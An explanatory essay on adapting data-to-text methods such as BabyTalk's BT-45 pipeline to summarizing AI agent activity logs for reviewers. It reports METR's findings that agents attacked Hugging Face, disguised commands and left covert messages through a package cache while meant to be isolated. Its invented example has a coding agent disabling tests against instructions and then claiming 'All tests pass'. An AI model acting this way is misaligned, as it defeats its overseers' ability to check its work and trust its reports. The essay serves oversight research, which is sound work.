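# Lessons from data-to-text generation for summarizing AI agent activity logs

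## Data-to-text generation and AI agent activity logs

Data-to-text generation produces prose from non-linguistic or structured records, such as sensor readings, tables and event databases. It is a branch of natural language generation, the field of building software that writes understandable text in human languages. Its systems have mostly served people who must make decisions from more data than they can look through, such as oil rig crews, engineers monitoring turbines and nurses starting a shift.

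AI agents have put many more people in that position. An agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, receives the result and chooses again. Every run leaves an activity log, a time-ordered record of what the agent wrote, did and got back. Many of these logs are too long for anyone to read whole, so the people responsible for the agents depend on summaries. Data-to-text researchers have worked for some forty years on how to write faithful summaries of long machine records.

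### A short history

Researchers define data-to-text generation slightly differently. Gkatzia, in *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems*, defines it in terms of numerical data and gives sensor series and event logs as examples. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who worked on many of the systems below, uses a broader definition in his textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2025): summarising and explaining non-linguistic data. Pauws, Gatt and colleagues (2018), in *Making effective use of healthcare data using data-to-text technology*, include even images and video among the possible inputs.

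In the 1980s, early data-to-text systems wrote stock-market reports. Weather forecasts followed. In the 1990s, Environment Canada used a system called FoG to write forecasts in English and French from forecasters' weather charts. SumTime, an Aberdeen project of the early 2000s, wrote forecasts for offshore oil rigs from the output of numerical weather models. *Choosing the content of textual summaries of large time-series data sets* (Yu, Reiter and colleagues, 2007) describes a later relative, SumTime-Turbine, which reduced 100 kilobytes or more of gas-turbine readings to a few sentences. *From data to text in the neonatal intensive care unit* (Gatt, Portet and colleagues, 2009) describes BabyTalk, a family of systems that summarized the records of newborn babies in intensive care for different readers, including parents. RotoWire, a dataset from 2017, pairs the statistics of professional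 basketball games with written reports of the same games. It helped move the field toward neural networks that learn from examples, and researchers later studied those networks' factual errors closely.

The best argument for summarizing data in prose comes from medicine. Pauws and colleagues cite experiments in which clinical staff made better decisions from summaries written by human experts than from trend graphs alone. Hospitals lack the time to write such summaries, since specialists in recent observational studies spent about 40% of their working hours on administration. A program could write them instead if its text were as good as the experts', and researchers have been working on that problem ever since.

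### Reiter's four stages

In *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems*, Reiter (2007) proposed a general design with four stages, each working on the output of the one before. Older designs had started from ready-made facts. Reiter extended the sequence back to the raw data, as Gatt and Krahmer (2017) explain in their survey of the field. Horacek (2016) later presented the design as the consensus architecture in *Data to Text*, a set of university lecture slides.

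Pauws and colleagues follow an example through BT-45, the BabyTalk system that summarizes 45 minutes of a baby's data. The input is three minutes of data from five sensor channels (heart rate, blood oxygen, mean blood pressure and two temperatures) and a record of a morphine dose at 10:39.

1. Signal analysis takes in raw readings and puts out patterns and trends. In the heart-rate channel it finds a sharp downward spike just before 10:40.
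2. Data interpretation takes in the patterns and puts out events that mean something to a specialist, along with relations between them. The spike becomes a bradycardia, a spell of slow heartbeat, with a score for its clinical importance.
3. Document planning takes in the events and puts out a document plan: the events worth mentioning, in order, with links such as cause between them. BT-45 keeps the morphine, the bradycardia, a fall in blood oxygen and a rise in blood pressure. It drops both temperatures, which held steady, and it puts the morphine first because the injection may have brought on some of the rest.
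4. Microplanning and realisation takes in the plan and puts out finished sentences. Here BT-45 joins the bradycardia and the blood-pressure rise in one sentence, since both concern the heart and circulation, and picks the word "momentary" over a figure in seconds.

The result is 23 words long. It mentions an injection of morphine at 10:39, a momentary bradycardia, a rise in mean blood pressure to 40 and a fall in oxygen saturation to 79. The plan contained a causal link, but the text does not state that the morphine caused anything, so a reader has to infer the link from the order of the sentences.

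A current language model asked to summarize a record performs all four stages in one pass and leaves no intermediate output to inspect. The stages are still useful for locating mistakes. If a summary of a coding agent's work lists failed tests as passed, the mistake is in interpretation. If it gives the test results correctly but omits that the agent also deleted a database, the mistake is in planning, even though every sentence is true.

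### What an activity log contains

Researchers also call an activity log a trajectory, a trace or a transcript. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic judges of agents, defines it as the combined list of user messages, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs from a run. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) distinguish four kinds of information in a single step: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took (such as a change to a file), and what the environment returned. For example, the log of a coding agent fixing a bug might start with the bug report, continue with file searches, edits and test runs, and end with a message to the user about the fix.

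Such a job often takes more than 40 steps, according to Huo and colleagues, and an office agent that processes a loan application with many documents might make hundreds of calls to other software, spread over several sub-agents. A long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), about the length of a novel, and most of that text has no bearing on any given failure. Tool results account for much of the bulk. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) lists their usual contents as wordy web pages, large blocks of structured data, stack traces (the printouts that programs leave when they crash) and repeated tool responses. Formats differ between agent frameworks, although shared conventions for recording agent runs have begun to spread in industry.

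Investigations of many runs at once are even larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board and the attack that roughly 700 of them made on the company Hugging Face. Three researchers had some 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

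### Who reads the logs, and for what

The person who set the agent's task wants to know whether to accept the work, correct it or start again. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for scientists whose agents carry out long investigations. It shows the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, its reasons, and the materials it produced. In a trial of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for watching and steering long runs, the developers asked eight participants 14 or 15 questions about each of four runs. The questions, which give a more exact idea of what such readers look for, covered the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, which files it produced, what it did in the terminal, and what went wrong. Both tools are visual, but a written summary for the same reader would have to answer much the same questions.

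Developers read logs to repair the agent. Huo and colleagues reduce the developers' task to finding out whether the agent failed, why, and at what point the failure became inevitable. That point is hard to find because an agent, unlike an ordinary program, seldom stops with an error message where it went wrong. It may continue for dozens of steps after a bad decision.

Evaluators have to label a run, for instance by deciding whether an agent was right to refuse a request. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of tool-using agents, software does most of the labeling. A case goes to a human reviewer when the automatic judges disagree or have low confidence, or when the evidence supports more than one reading of what the agent did. The reviewer gets a packet containing the disputed stretch of the log, the state of the environment before and after, and the judges' verdicts. Because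 that stretch was selected beforehand, a reviewer who works from the packet alone will miss a decisive step elsewhere in the log.

Incident investigators, such as METR's team, have the broadest task. They reconstruct events from many logs, and companies and regulators may act on their reports. A single summary could hardly serve all of these people. BabyTalk's developers had the same problem when they wrote for both parents and staff in different roles.

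### Summaries and self-reports

Most agents finish with a message describing what they did. This self-report is often the only account a busy user reads. A summary from a separate system may look similar, but it can be based on the log instead of the self-report.

*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) contains a clear example of the separate kind. A parser extracts the action steps from a coding agent's log, and a language model condenses them under four headings: the task's goal, the parts of the code the agent explored, the edits it made, and its overall path. The instructions tell the model to describe observable actions and edits, and not to infer correctness or reasoning that the log does not show. The example applies only partly to human reviewers, for two reasons. The summaries feed a statistical model that predicts benchmark scores, so nobody has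 to make decisions based on them. The summarizing model also gets a reference solution to the programming task, which helps it recognize the relevant files but would not be available to someone reviewing real work.

A summarizing model can repeat the agent's claims, including mistaken ones, because the agent's own messages are part of the log. Using a separate model to write the summary therefore does not guarantee that the summary is independent of the agent's account.

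### Earlier attempts at the same task

People had tried to summarize logs of actions before AI agents were common. In *Summary Cycles*, Block, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to generate handover notes for intelligence analysts taking over a colleague's unfinished work, using a record of the colleague's clicks and searches. Their logs came from university students who had spent 90 minutes on a fictional case with 103 documents, such as bank transactions and intercepted emails. Hand-made templates, one for each of 11 kinds of action, turned each logged action into a plain sentence. A session averaged nearly 13,800 tokens, more than three times what the GPT-3.5 model of the day accepted, so the researchers split each session into ten segments. The model summarized the segments in order, given its earlier summaries, and then wrote an overall summary.

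The researchers found the output promising, but they tested only three sessions, and a single author wrote the human summaries used as the standard. That author also had the participants' think-aloud remarks, which the researchers kept out of the model's input, so the human summaries could include reasons that were unavailable to the model. Changing the description of the intended audience or adding an example summary to the prompt made little difference to the scores.

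Robot missions are more like agent runs because the record comes from a machine with an objective. Gkatzia's survey includes a 2011 system for autonomous underwater vehicles. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) simulated missions at sea and logged whatever affected a vehicle's behaviour, such as its objective, its heading and the distance to obstacles. They then trained language models to answer an operator's questions about why the vehicle is turning back, what would happen if someone cancelled its return, and why it is not still surveying. The operator asks during the mission and can still step in, whereas the reader of an agent's log usually reads it after the run has ended.

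### How far the comparison holds

A baby's chart and an agent's log are both sequences of entries in time, and both contain far more than their readers can use. Those readers have decisions to make, so a wrong summary can do harm. A clinician might treat the wrong problem. Huo and colleagues raise the risk that a bank might keep using a loan-approval agent that breaks its compliance rules. Errors in basketball summaries, such as a wrong rebound count, don't cause this kind of harm.

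The most obvious difference is that a log consists largely of words. Gatt and Krahmer define natural language generation as producing text or speech from non-linguistic input, so on a strict reading, summarizing an activity log falls outside the definition. Having words as input makes the job easier in one respect, because a tool call names its action and a program doesn't need signal processing to detect that the agent deleted a file. But a program can also copy "all tests pass" from an agent's message without checking the test output a few lines above. This kind of error can't happen with sensor data such as a heart-rate trace, which contains no sentences to copy.

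Those words also come from the agent under review. A heart monitor can give a false reading, for example from a loose probe, but it doesn't interpret what is happening. An agent comments on its work throughout, and its commentary may rest on a mistake. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands the user's instruction at the first step and builds on the misunderstanding until it ends in an infinite loop. Its messages along the way could be coherent and sincere but still wrong about what the user wanted. Even the tool calls can be misleading. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands as other commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

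Good examples of finished summaries are also scarce. Gkatzia lists the shortage of data with matching texts among the main challenges in data-to-text generation, and adds that experts are hard to recruit and differ over both the words they use and the events they mention. Still, doctors and forecasters write reports as part of their jobs, and developers can study those reports. BT-45's "momentary" came from an analysis of how doctors wrote about bradycardias. No profession routinely writes up agent runs. Block and colleagues had to write their own example summaries, and Gavriilidis and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate the 8,051 explanations in their dataset. A system that learns from generated explanations will tend to reproduce the good and bad habits of the model that wrote them.

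The last difference is the range of events that can occur. BT-45's developers catalogued the events and treatments that occur in neonatal care, Block and colleagues needed 11 templates, and the simulated vessels had a fixed repertoire of behaviours. An agent with a command line can do nearly anything that a computer can do. In an extreme case from METR's investigation, agents that were supposed to work in isolation discovered that they could leave messages for one another by creating directories in the cache of a package repository, the service from which they installed software. Each message appears in the log as a routine-looking request to that service. Nobody listing event types in advance would have thought to include messages left this way.

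## Turning a raw log into events

Before BT-45 wrote about a baby, it turned the sensor readings and the staff's entries into events, each with a type, a start, an end and an importance. This covers signal analysis and data interpretation, the first two of Reiter's four stages. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (Portet et al., 2009) describes how BT-45 did both, largely with explicit rules and fixed limits. The rules are simple enough to apply by hand to a baby's chart or an agent's log.

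### Patterns in the readings

Equipment in an intensive care unit may measure up to ten quantities every second, or almost a million readings a day. Hunter, Gatt and colleagues, in *Using Natural Language Generation Technology to Improve Information Flows*, describe such data as noisy and full of artefacts, which are readings caused by a fault such as a loose probe rather than by the baby. BT-45 first removes artefacts, using a model of the values a baby's body can produce, and then treats the remaining readings as correct.

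The system then searches the remaining readings for patterns. It uses thresholds to find events that doctors already have names for, so a heart rate below a set limit becomes a bradycardia. A more general detector finds abrupt changes that have no name, by looking for any change larger than 10% of a channel's possible range within 30 seconds. Oxygen saturation runs from 0 to 100%, so a move of more than 10 points in that time counts. If the value soon returns, the change is a spike, and if it stays at the new level, the change is a step. Slower movements become trends. To find them, BT-45 divides each channel into stretches that a straight line fits well. It starts with many short stretches and joins neighbours as long as one line still fits both.

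Each event also gets an importance score from 0 to 100. Medical experts set some scores in advance, for example to make sure a surgical operation always appears in the summary. The program computes others from the signal, for instance from how long a pattern lasted.

A mistake in signal analysis can reach the finished text. Hunter and colleagues print two summaries of the same 45 minutes, one by BT-45 and one by medical experts. BT-45's text mentions falls in oxygen saturation "down to 0", while the lowest saturation in the experts' text is 20%. A zero is more likely to come from a sensor that has lost its signal than from a living baby, so artefact removal probably missed a bad reading and the next stage treated it as real.

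### From patterns to medical events

Data interpretation replaces groups of small events with larger ones that mean something to a clinician. Portet and colleagues call this "abstraction", and BT-45 does it in three ways.

- **Sequencing** groups repeated events. Spikes that occur within 600 seconds of each other become one sequence. In the summary that Hunter and colleagues print, this produces "3 successive bradycardias down to 69".
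- **Merging** joins small adjustments. A nurse who tunes the oxygen supply through settings of 26, 27, 32 and 28 has made four entries, but BT-45 treats them as one change.
- **Translation** gives a combination of events a new name. A breathing tube that comes out and goes back in becomes a re-intubation. In the printed case, the experts note the removal of the tube at 17:02 and a new tube in place by 17:08. BT-45 writes that the baby "was re-intubated successfully".

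All three discard detail. The sequence of bradycardias keeps a count and a lowest value but loses the individual times, and the merged oxygen change hides the brief rise to 32. Translation also adds information. No sensor measures a re-intubation, so the program needs medical knowledge to recognize one. BabyTalk's developers stored that knowledge in an ontology, a catalogue of concepts and their relations, which they were extending to about 1,800 concepts.

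A second set of rules links events. CAUSES means one event brought about another. INCLUDES joins a whole to its parts, such as a re-intubation to the removal and insertion of the tube. ASSOCIATES joins related events when neither explains the other, such as a slow heartbeat and a fall in oxygen at the same time.

Many of these rules depend on time. One causal rule requires the second event to follow within 100 seconds of the first. Fixed limits like this had worked better on gas turbines, whose sensors record times automatically. On a ward, people enter many of the events. Hunter and colleagues report that staff record most of them after they happen and some before. Suppose a nurse gives a drug at 10:39 but enters it at 10:45, and the baby's heart slows at 10:40 and again at 10:46. The rule would link the drug to the second episode and miss the first, which came a minute after the real dose.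 Changing the limit would not fix this, because the recorded times are wrong.

### Parsing agent logs

An agent's log is already divided into steps, so it needs no spike detector. It does need a parser, a program that splits each entry into its parts, because agents record the same things in different ways. Huo and colleagues describe raw agent logs as flat text without a common standard. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) had to write a separate parser for each of the three coding agents they studied in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*. Two of the agents, RepairAgent and OpenHands, saved structured files with different layouts. AutoCodeRover's output was only partly structured, so its parser searched for the names of known tools and treated the text before each tool call as the agent's reasoning. Each parser produced a list of triples containing a thought, an action and its result. The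 120 logs yielded 2,822 triples.

*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to convert logs to almost the same format, a table with columns for thought, action and observation. A language model then shortens any cell that exceeds a length limit, and other models diagnose the failure and write a report. Six specialists scored these reports and reports by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on the same underlying model, without knowing which system had written each one. TraceSIR's reports scored 3 to 15 points higher out of 100. The comparison covers the whole system, so the table accounts for at most part of the gain. Shortening long cells could also remove the most important line, which in a test report may be a single count near the end.

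Shared formats could make many of these parsers unnecessary. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, for example, covers the complete history of a run, including user messages, agent responses, tool calls and feedback from the environment. The Go programming language project has a package for reading ATIF files and presents the format as a solution to competing log formats.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, records each operation as a span with a start and an end. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardizes the names of operations, such as "invoke_agent" and "execute_tool", and provides a field for the error type when an operation fails. Greptime (2026), a database company, noted in May 2026 that the conventions still had "Development" status, so they were not yet stable.

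A span has a type, a start and an end, much like one of BT-45's events, but its type is too general to be useful to a reviewer. Running the tests and deleting a database both count as the operation "execute_tool". The span's name also includes the tool's name, but an agent can do both jobs with the same command-line tool. The conventions also make it optional to record the messages exchanged with the model, so a compliant log can lack the text that would show what the agent was doing.

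Logs contain artefacts too. A download may time out because a server is overloaded, or a flaky test may fail at random even though nobody changed the code. Deleting these steps is riskier than deleting impossible heart rates, because the agent reacts to the fault, and its reaction may matter more than the fault itself. Deleting routine-looking steps is also risky. In the Hugging Face case, a filter that removed ordinary requests to the package repository would also have removed the messages agents were leaving for one another.

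### Naming what the agent did

Recent systems mostly label an agent's actions with categories from a short fixed list. Bouzenia and Pradel use eight: explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain. They categorized steps automatically when the agent used a known tool, and read the rest themselves, including terminal commands. They left out the 8.3% of actions that fitted no category, which is reasonable in a study of common patterns, but those may be the actions a reviewer most needs to see.

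*From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool for watching and correcting coding agents. VibeTrace distinguishes 12 basic actions in seven categories, one of which covers both shell commands and handing work to another agent. *Agent ATO* (2026) starts from console logs, which are in time order but do not clearly show what kind of interaction each line represents. It classifies the interactions and draws them on a timeline so that people can compare runs. These vocabularies are very small compared with an ontology of 1,800 concepts for a single hospital specialty.

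Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, come closer to BT-45's translation rules. Their program first labels each step as reading, writing, executing, searching or thinking. It then divides the run into phases according to fixed rules:

- orientation, the inspection and searching before the first edit
- implementation, the edits themselves
- validation, runs of tests or builds
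- debugging, edits that follow a failed test
- finalization, the last actions after a successful test or before the agent stops

The same edit can therefore count as implementation or debugging, depending on what came before it. The rules tend to produce a few long phases rather than many short ones. They take little compute and always give the same result for the same log, but they rely on a typical order of work. If a run starts with a command instead of file inspection, the program may find no phases and label the entire run as implementation.

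Retries need to be grouped into sequences. Bouzenia and Pradel use the label "Repetition" when an agent performs the same action twice in a row with no new effect, and they found that such cycles are typical of failed runs. Their definition is a better grouping rule than BT-45's 600 seconds because it depends on what the steps did rather than the time between them. Five identical downloads that all time out can become one event with a count of five. If the agent changes the command on the fifth attempt, such as by requesting an older version, a summary that mentions only "five attempts" omits the agent's decision to try something different.

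A language model can also condense a log directly. The process summaries in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* describe every run under the same four headings, which makes runs by different agents easy to compare, but none of the headings is for test results. On a scale where 0 means the same content, the average distance between summaries of two runs on the same task was 0.158 when one run succeeded and the other failed, and 0.153 when both had the same outcome. For the agents' submitted code changes, the distances were 0.265 and about 0.233. The summaries therefore barely distinguish success from failure. This was adequate for their purpose, which was to describe how the agents worked, but someone deciding whether to accept a piece of work would need the test results too.

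*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) describes SySLLM, a system that summarizes agents that have learned by trial and error to play simple games on a grid. Their logs are more like a baby's chart, with only positions, objects and coded moves and no text written by the agents. Fixed rules first turn each state and action into text, such as "The player is facing right. Inventory: 2 wood, 1 stone." A language model then uses these captions from many games to describe the agent's habits.

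Specialists who had watched videos of the same agents wrote their own descriptions. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the specialists' points, and the specialists agreed with 84% of the points in the summaries, with partial matches counting as half. Turning data into words before summarizing it can introduce errors. For example, all the specialists rejected the statement that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The captions describe the objects around the agent at every step, and the model may have reported this as the agent's behaviour.

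### An invented example: the library upgrade

The following log is invented. A user asks a coding agent to upgrade a library and make the tests pass without changing the tests.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Test run: 212 pass, 6 fail |
| 10:05 to 10:19 | Four attempts to install the new version; the last succeeds |
| 10:31 | Code edit |
| 10:40 | Test run: 214 pass, 4 fail |
| 10:48 | Code edit |
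| 10:52 | Edit marking three tests "skip" |
| 10:55 | Test run: 215 pass, 3 skipped |
| 11:10 | Final message: "All tests pass" |

Each test run covers 218 tests. The totals do not show which tests the agent skipped, but test reports usually list tests by name. Suppose the names show that the three skipped tests were among the four still failing at 10:40. Then exactly one test went from failing to passing between 10:40 and 10:55, and the other three were no longer run.

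Applying BT-45's method to this log gives eight events. The scores are also invented, but they follow a policy. Events that violate the user's instructions score above 90, much as BabyTalk's experts made sure that surgery was always reported. The final message and the latest test result score 80 or more because the user will rely on them. Ordinary edits and outdated test results score 50 or less.

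| Event | Time | Importance | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test run, 6 failures | 10:02 | 50 | |
| Library upgrade | 10:05 to 10:19 | 70 | INCLUDES four install attempts |
| First code edit | 10:31 | 45 | ASSOCIATES with second test run |
| Second test run, 4 failures | 10:40 | 40 | |
| Second code edit | 10:48 | 45 | ASSOCIATES with last test run |
| Disabling of three tests | 10:52 | 95 | CAUSES the three skips in the last test run; CONFLICTS with the task |
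| Last test run, 3 skipped | 10:55 | 80 | |
| Final message | 11:10 | 85 | CONFLICTS with last test run |

BabyTalk's BT-45 has no CONFLICTS link because a heart monitor receives no instructions and makes no claims. Agents do both. Bouzenia and Pradel's human labels include a similar category, "Misinterpretation", which applies when, for example, a test fails and the agent's next thought is that it has fixed the bug.

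The importance of the edit at 10:52 depends on the task. If the user had asked the agent to skip broken tests for now, the same edit would be routine. BT-45 could score many events by type, since surgery on a baby is always important, but a program for agent logs has to read the user's instructions before it can score an event.

The edit is also easy to miss when a program names the steps. The parser of Zhou and colleagues would label it a writing step, like the two code edits. Because it follows a failed test, the parser would count it as debugging, though it might instead label the whole run as implementation because the run starts with a test command. Under Bouzenia and Pradel's categories, a labeler could reasonably file the edit under "generate fix", since the agent made it to get rid of failures. A translation rule would be even more misleading if it turned everything from 10:31 to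 10:55 into one event called "repaired the failing tests". The log fits that pattern because it has edits between test runs and no failures at the end, but the description is false for three of the tests. A program can avoid this mistake by checking which file an edit changed and whether fewer tests ran afterward.

The four install attempts are safe to group only if they were the same. If the first three failed because the server timed out, one event with a count is enough. If the fourth succeeded because the agent chose a different version of the library, the user may not have the upgrade they asked for, and the change needs its own event.

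### When closeness in time misleads

Software usually records the time of each step in a log, so agent logs avoid the late entries that caused trouble on the ward. BT-45's causal rule would still fail on the upgrade log. Apart from the install attempts, the shortest gap between two steps is three minutes, so with a limit of 100 seconds the rule would find no causes among them, even though disabling three tests obviously led to three skips. The gaps in an agent log depend on how long the model takes to write and how long the tools take to run, whereas the delay between a drug and its effect in a baby at least reflects how the body works.

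A longer limit produces false links. A ten-minute limit, for example, would link the edit at 10:31 to the better test result at 10:40, and a summary could then state that the edit fixed two tests. But the library upgrade had finished at 10:19, and nobody ran the tests between the upgrade and the edit. The upgrade alone might have fixed both tests, or it might have fixed three and the edit broken one that used to pass. The rule would exclude the upgrade because it ended 21 minutes before the test run. The table therefore has only ASSOCIATES between the edit and the test result.

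The change from four failures to none raises a similar problem. Disabling the tests was the closest earlier step, so a nearest-cause rule would attribute the whole improvement to it, although it can explain only three of the four. The edit at 10:48 probably made the fourth test pass, but that test could also be flaky.

The log often contains better evidence of a causal link than timing. The edit at 10:52 names three tests, and the report at 10:55 lists the same three as skipped. This match supports a causal link whether the gap is three minutes or three hours. Some tools already record such connections. According to Huo and colleagues, a system called Graphectory turns a log into a graph whose points are the agent's actions. Some lines show the order of the actions, and others show how the agent moved through the project's structure. If an edit and a failing test concern the same part of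 the code, a causal link is more plausible but not certain.

With software, unlike on a ward, a developer can also restore the code as it was at 10:19, with the new library but without the edit, and run the tests again. If six tests fail, the edit probably fixed two of them. If the same four fail as at 10:40, the improvement came from the upgrade and not the edit. Repeating each run a few times would expose flaky tests. The method requires a saved copy of the code at each step, which many teams have, but it would not work for actions the agent cannot undo, such as sending an email.

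Repeating the agent's whole run is less conclusive. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of runs on 49 tasks, one with a skill (a short document of instructions attached to the agent) and one without. The skills raised the share of tests passed by only 0.3 percentage points on average, but the program found 522 instances of behaviour that fitted known patterns of influence, such as copying an unsuitable version number from the document. The researchers do not call these differences causal effects. A model can make different choices on two runs of the same task, so some may be due to chance.

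Distant causes are the hardest to find. Bouzenia and Pradel labeled relations only within a step or between neighboring steps, about 14,000 pairs, because longer connections are difficult to label consistently. But Huo and colleagues warn that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. If the agent in the example had installed the wrong version at 10:19, every later edit might have been an attempt to work around that mistake. Links between neighboring steps would then show a series of sensible repairs, but not why the agent needed them.

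## Choosing which events to report

Even after grouping, 45 minutes in intensive care can produce more events than fit in a short text. Data-to-text researchers call choosing which ones to mention "content selection". In Reiter's design, this step is part of document planning.

### BT-45's key-event algorithm

BT-45 builds its text around a few key events. It uses the importance scores and links that data interpretation has already produced, and proceeds in four steps:

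1. Take the most important events as key events.
2. Start a paragraph for each key event.
3. Add the events linked to it, such as its cause or its parts.
4. Add events that happened at the same time.

Two importance thresholds and a length limit restrict which events appear. An event above the high threshold always appears, and an event below the low threshold never does, even if it is linked to a key event. Events between the two thresholds appear if there is room and one of the steps reaches them.

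The third and fourth steps add events that score too low to be included on their own. A small fall in blood oxygen may not be worth reporting by itself, but it helps a doctor understand a slow heartbeat at the same moment. A program that listed only the ten highest-scoring events would leave out such context and produce a set of unconnected facts.

### The algorithm on the upgrade log

The invented log of the library upgrade has eight scored events, so the algorithm is easy to run by hand. In this example, the high threshold is 80, the low threshold is 45, and the text may have two paragraphs. An event already included in one paragraph does not start another.

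The disabling of three tests has the highest score, 95, and becomes the first key event. Its paragraph takes in the last test run through the CAUSES link. The final message, at 85, is the next key event. Its only link is to the last test run, which already has a place. Nothing else happened at the same time as either key event, so the fourth step adds nothing. The text could read:

> The agent disabled three tests at 10:52, although the user had asked it not to change the tests. In the last test run, 215 tests passed and the three disabled ones did not run. At 11:10 the agent reported that all tests pass.

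This gives the user the most important fact but omits the library upgrade, which was the requested task. The upgrade scored 70, too low to guarantee its inclusion, and it has no link to either key event. Adding a third paragraph would include it, but a better fix would be to score the outcome of the requested task above the high threshold in every run, since users always need to know whether the agent did what they asked.

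The result also depends on the score for disabling the tests. If the program had scored this as an ordinary edit, at 45, it would have chosen the final message as the first key event and included the last test run with it. The upgrade would have taken the second paragraph. The user would then read that three tests did not run, but not that the agent had disabled them. Following links two steps out from a key event would recover the disabling through the last test run. It would also add the second code edit, and could add many more events in a log with hundreds of them.

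The fourth step is less useful for agents than for babies. Two changes in a baby's body at the same time are probably related. A single agent usually does one thing at a time, so the step finds nothing. When several sub-agents run in parallel, two simultaneous events may belong to unrelated jobs.

### Learning the choice from human writers

BT-45's developers based their rules on a study of summaries that medical experts had written. Developers have to repeat that work in every new field. Duboue and McKeown, in *Statistical Acquisition of Content Selection Rules for Natural Language Generation*, call content selection "quite domain dependent" and set out to learn the rules from texts paired with the data behind them. Their program decided separately whether to include each piece of data.

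Separate decisions can produce an odd selection. In American football, a report that gives the passing figures of one quarterback normally gives the other's too, at least when both have scored. Barzilay and Lapata (2005), in *Collective Content Selection for Concept-To-Text Generation*, therefore choose all the entries for a game at once. They look for the selection with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ ind⁻(x) over selected entries + Σ ind⁺(x) over omitted entries + Σ λ over linked pairs that the selection splits

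Here ind⁺(x) measures how strongly entry x's own attributes favour including it, and ind⁻(x) how strongly they favour leaving it out. The weight λ is the penalty for selecting only one of two linked entries.

Suppose that, in the upgrade log, the last test run scores 1.8 for inclusion and 0.2 against. The edit that disabled the tests, again mistaken for an ordinary one, scores 0.8 for and 1.2 against, so a program judging it alone would omit it. The link between the two has a weight of 0.6. Selecting only the test run gives a total penalty of 0.2 (for including the test run) + 0.8 (for omitting the edit) + 0.6 (for separating linked entries) = 1.6. Selecting both gives 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4, the lowest total of any selection, so the program includes the edit because of the link. The number of possible selections doubles with every added entry, but a standard algorithm for dividing a network in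 two with the smallest penalty finds the best selection exactly and quickly.

Barzilay and Lapata's program learns the links from data. It tests a link between any two types of entry that share an attribute, such as the same player, and keeps the link if a statistical test shows that writers' decisions about the two are related. In agent logs, the shared attribute could be a file or a test name. The program was trained on 468 reports of professional games from 2003 and 2004, most by Associated Press journalists, along with the official statistics. Automatic matching found about 60% of the passing entries in the reports, but only 3% of the nearly 84,000 entries for individual plays. Choosing entries together raised the F-score by 10% over a standard classifier. The F-score combines the share of chosen entries that were right with the share of right entries that the program found.

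Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, addressed the same concern in neural networks. Earlier networks had generated text directly from the table of statistics and had chosen content poorly. The new model first compares each record with all the others and adjusts its weight, since a player's rebounds are more likely to be worth mentioning if the player also scored heavily. It then writes a plan, a sequence of pointers to records in the table, and generates the text from that plan. The model outperformed strong earlier systems on the RotoWire basketball data, which averages 628 records per game and 337 words per report.

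RotoWire doesn't include plans for a model to learn from, so Puduppully and colleagues extracted them from the journalists' reports. Their program looked for names and values that matched the table. It was 94% accurate on unseen text and recovered about 80% of the facts it could have found. One report describes the Boston Celtics' win over the Indiana Pacers as a contest between two teams weakened by injuries. The plan extracted from it contains the score, shooting percentages and players' totals but not the injuries, because the table had no column for them.

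A learned selector for agent logs would also miss anything the event builder has not recorded. It would need thousands of logs with good human summaries, which do not exist. Because it imitates what writers usually mention, it would have few examples of rare but important events to learn from, such as an agent disabling tests. The explicit plan is worth keeping, because a developer can check it to see whether a missing fact was never chosen or was lost in the writing.

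### What BT-45 left out

A trial with doctors and nurses exposed gaps in how BT-45 selects events, including one that concerned faulty sensors. BT-45 removes artefacts before it looks for events, which is sensible if the reader wants to know about the baby. But sometimes the right action was to check the sensors, and then the reader needed the removed readings.

In agent logs the counterpart is a tool fault, and here too the best action may be to repair the equipment rather than judge the work. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, from trials of a review tool that they attached to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex had to compare a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. A Windows permission error stopped the experiment from running normally, so Codex switched to a fallback. The fallback handled random numbers differently, which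 made the comparison unfair. Without the review tool, Codex reported the switch but not its effect on the experiment. With it, Codex found the difference, corrected it and ran the new method again. The new method still beat the baseline, but its score changed from 30.6 to 28.6 (lower is better). A filter that deleted the permission error as noise would have removed the reason Codex switched to the fallback.

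BT-45 also gave no overview of uneventful periods. Its algorithm selects the most important events, and in a calm 45 minutes even those may be trivial. The reader then gets a text about small disturbances when the right decision is to do nothing.

Many agent runs need no action from the reviewer either. If the agent in the upgrade log had repaired all six tests properly, the most useful sentence would have been "All 218 tests ran and passed, and the agent changed no test files." Neither half describes a single event. To write the second half, a program has to check every edit and every terminal command that could have altered a file. Selection rules that only choose from a list of events, including learned ones, cannot produce such a sentence. Barzilay and Lapata restrict their learned method to information already in the database and do not try to infer new facts.

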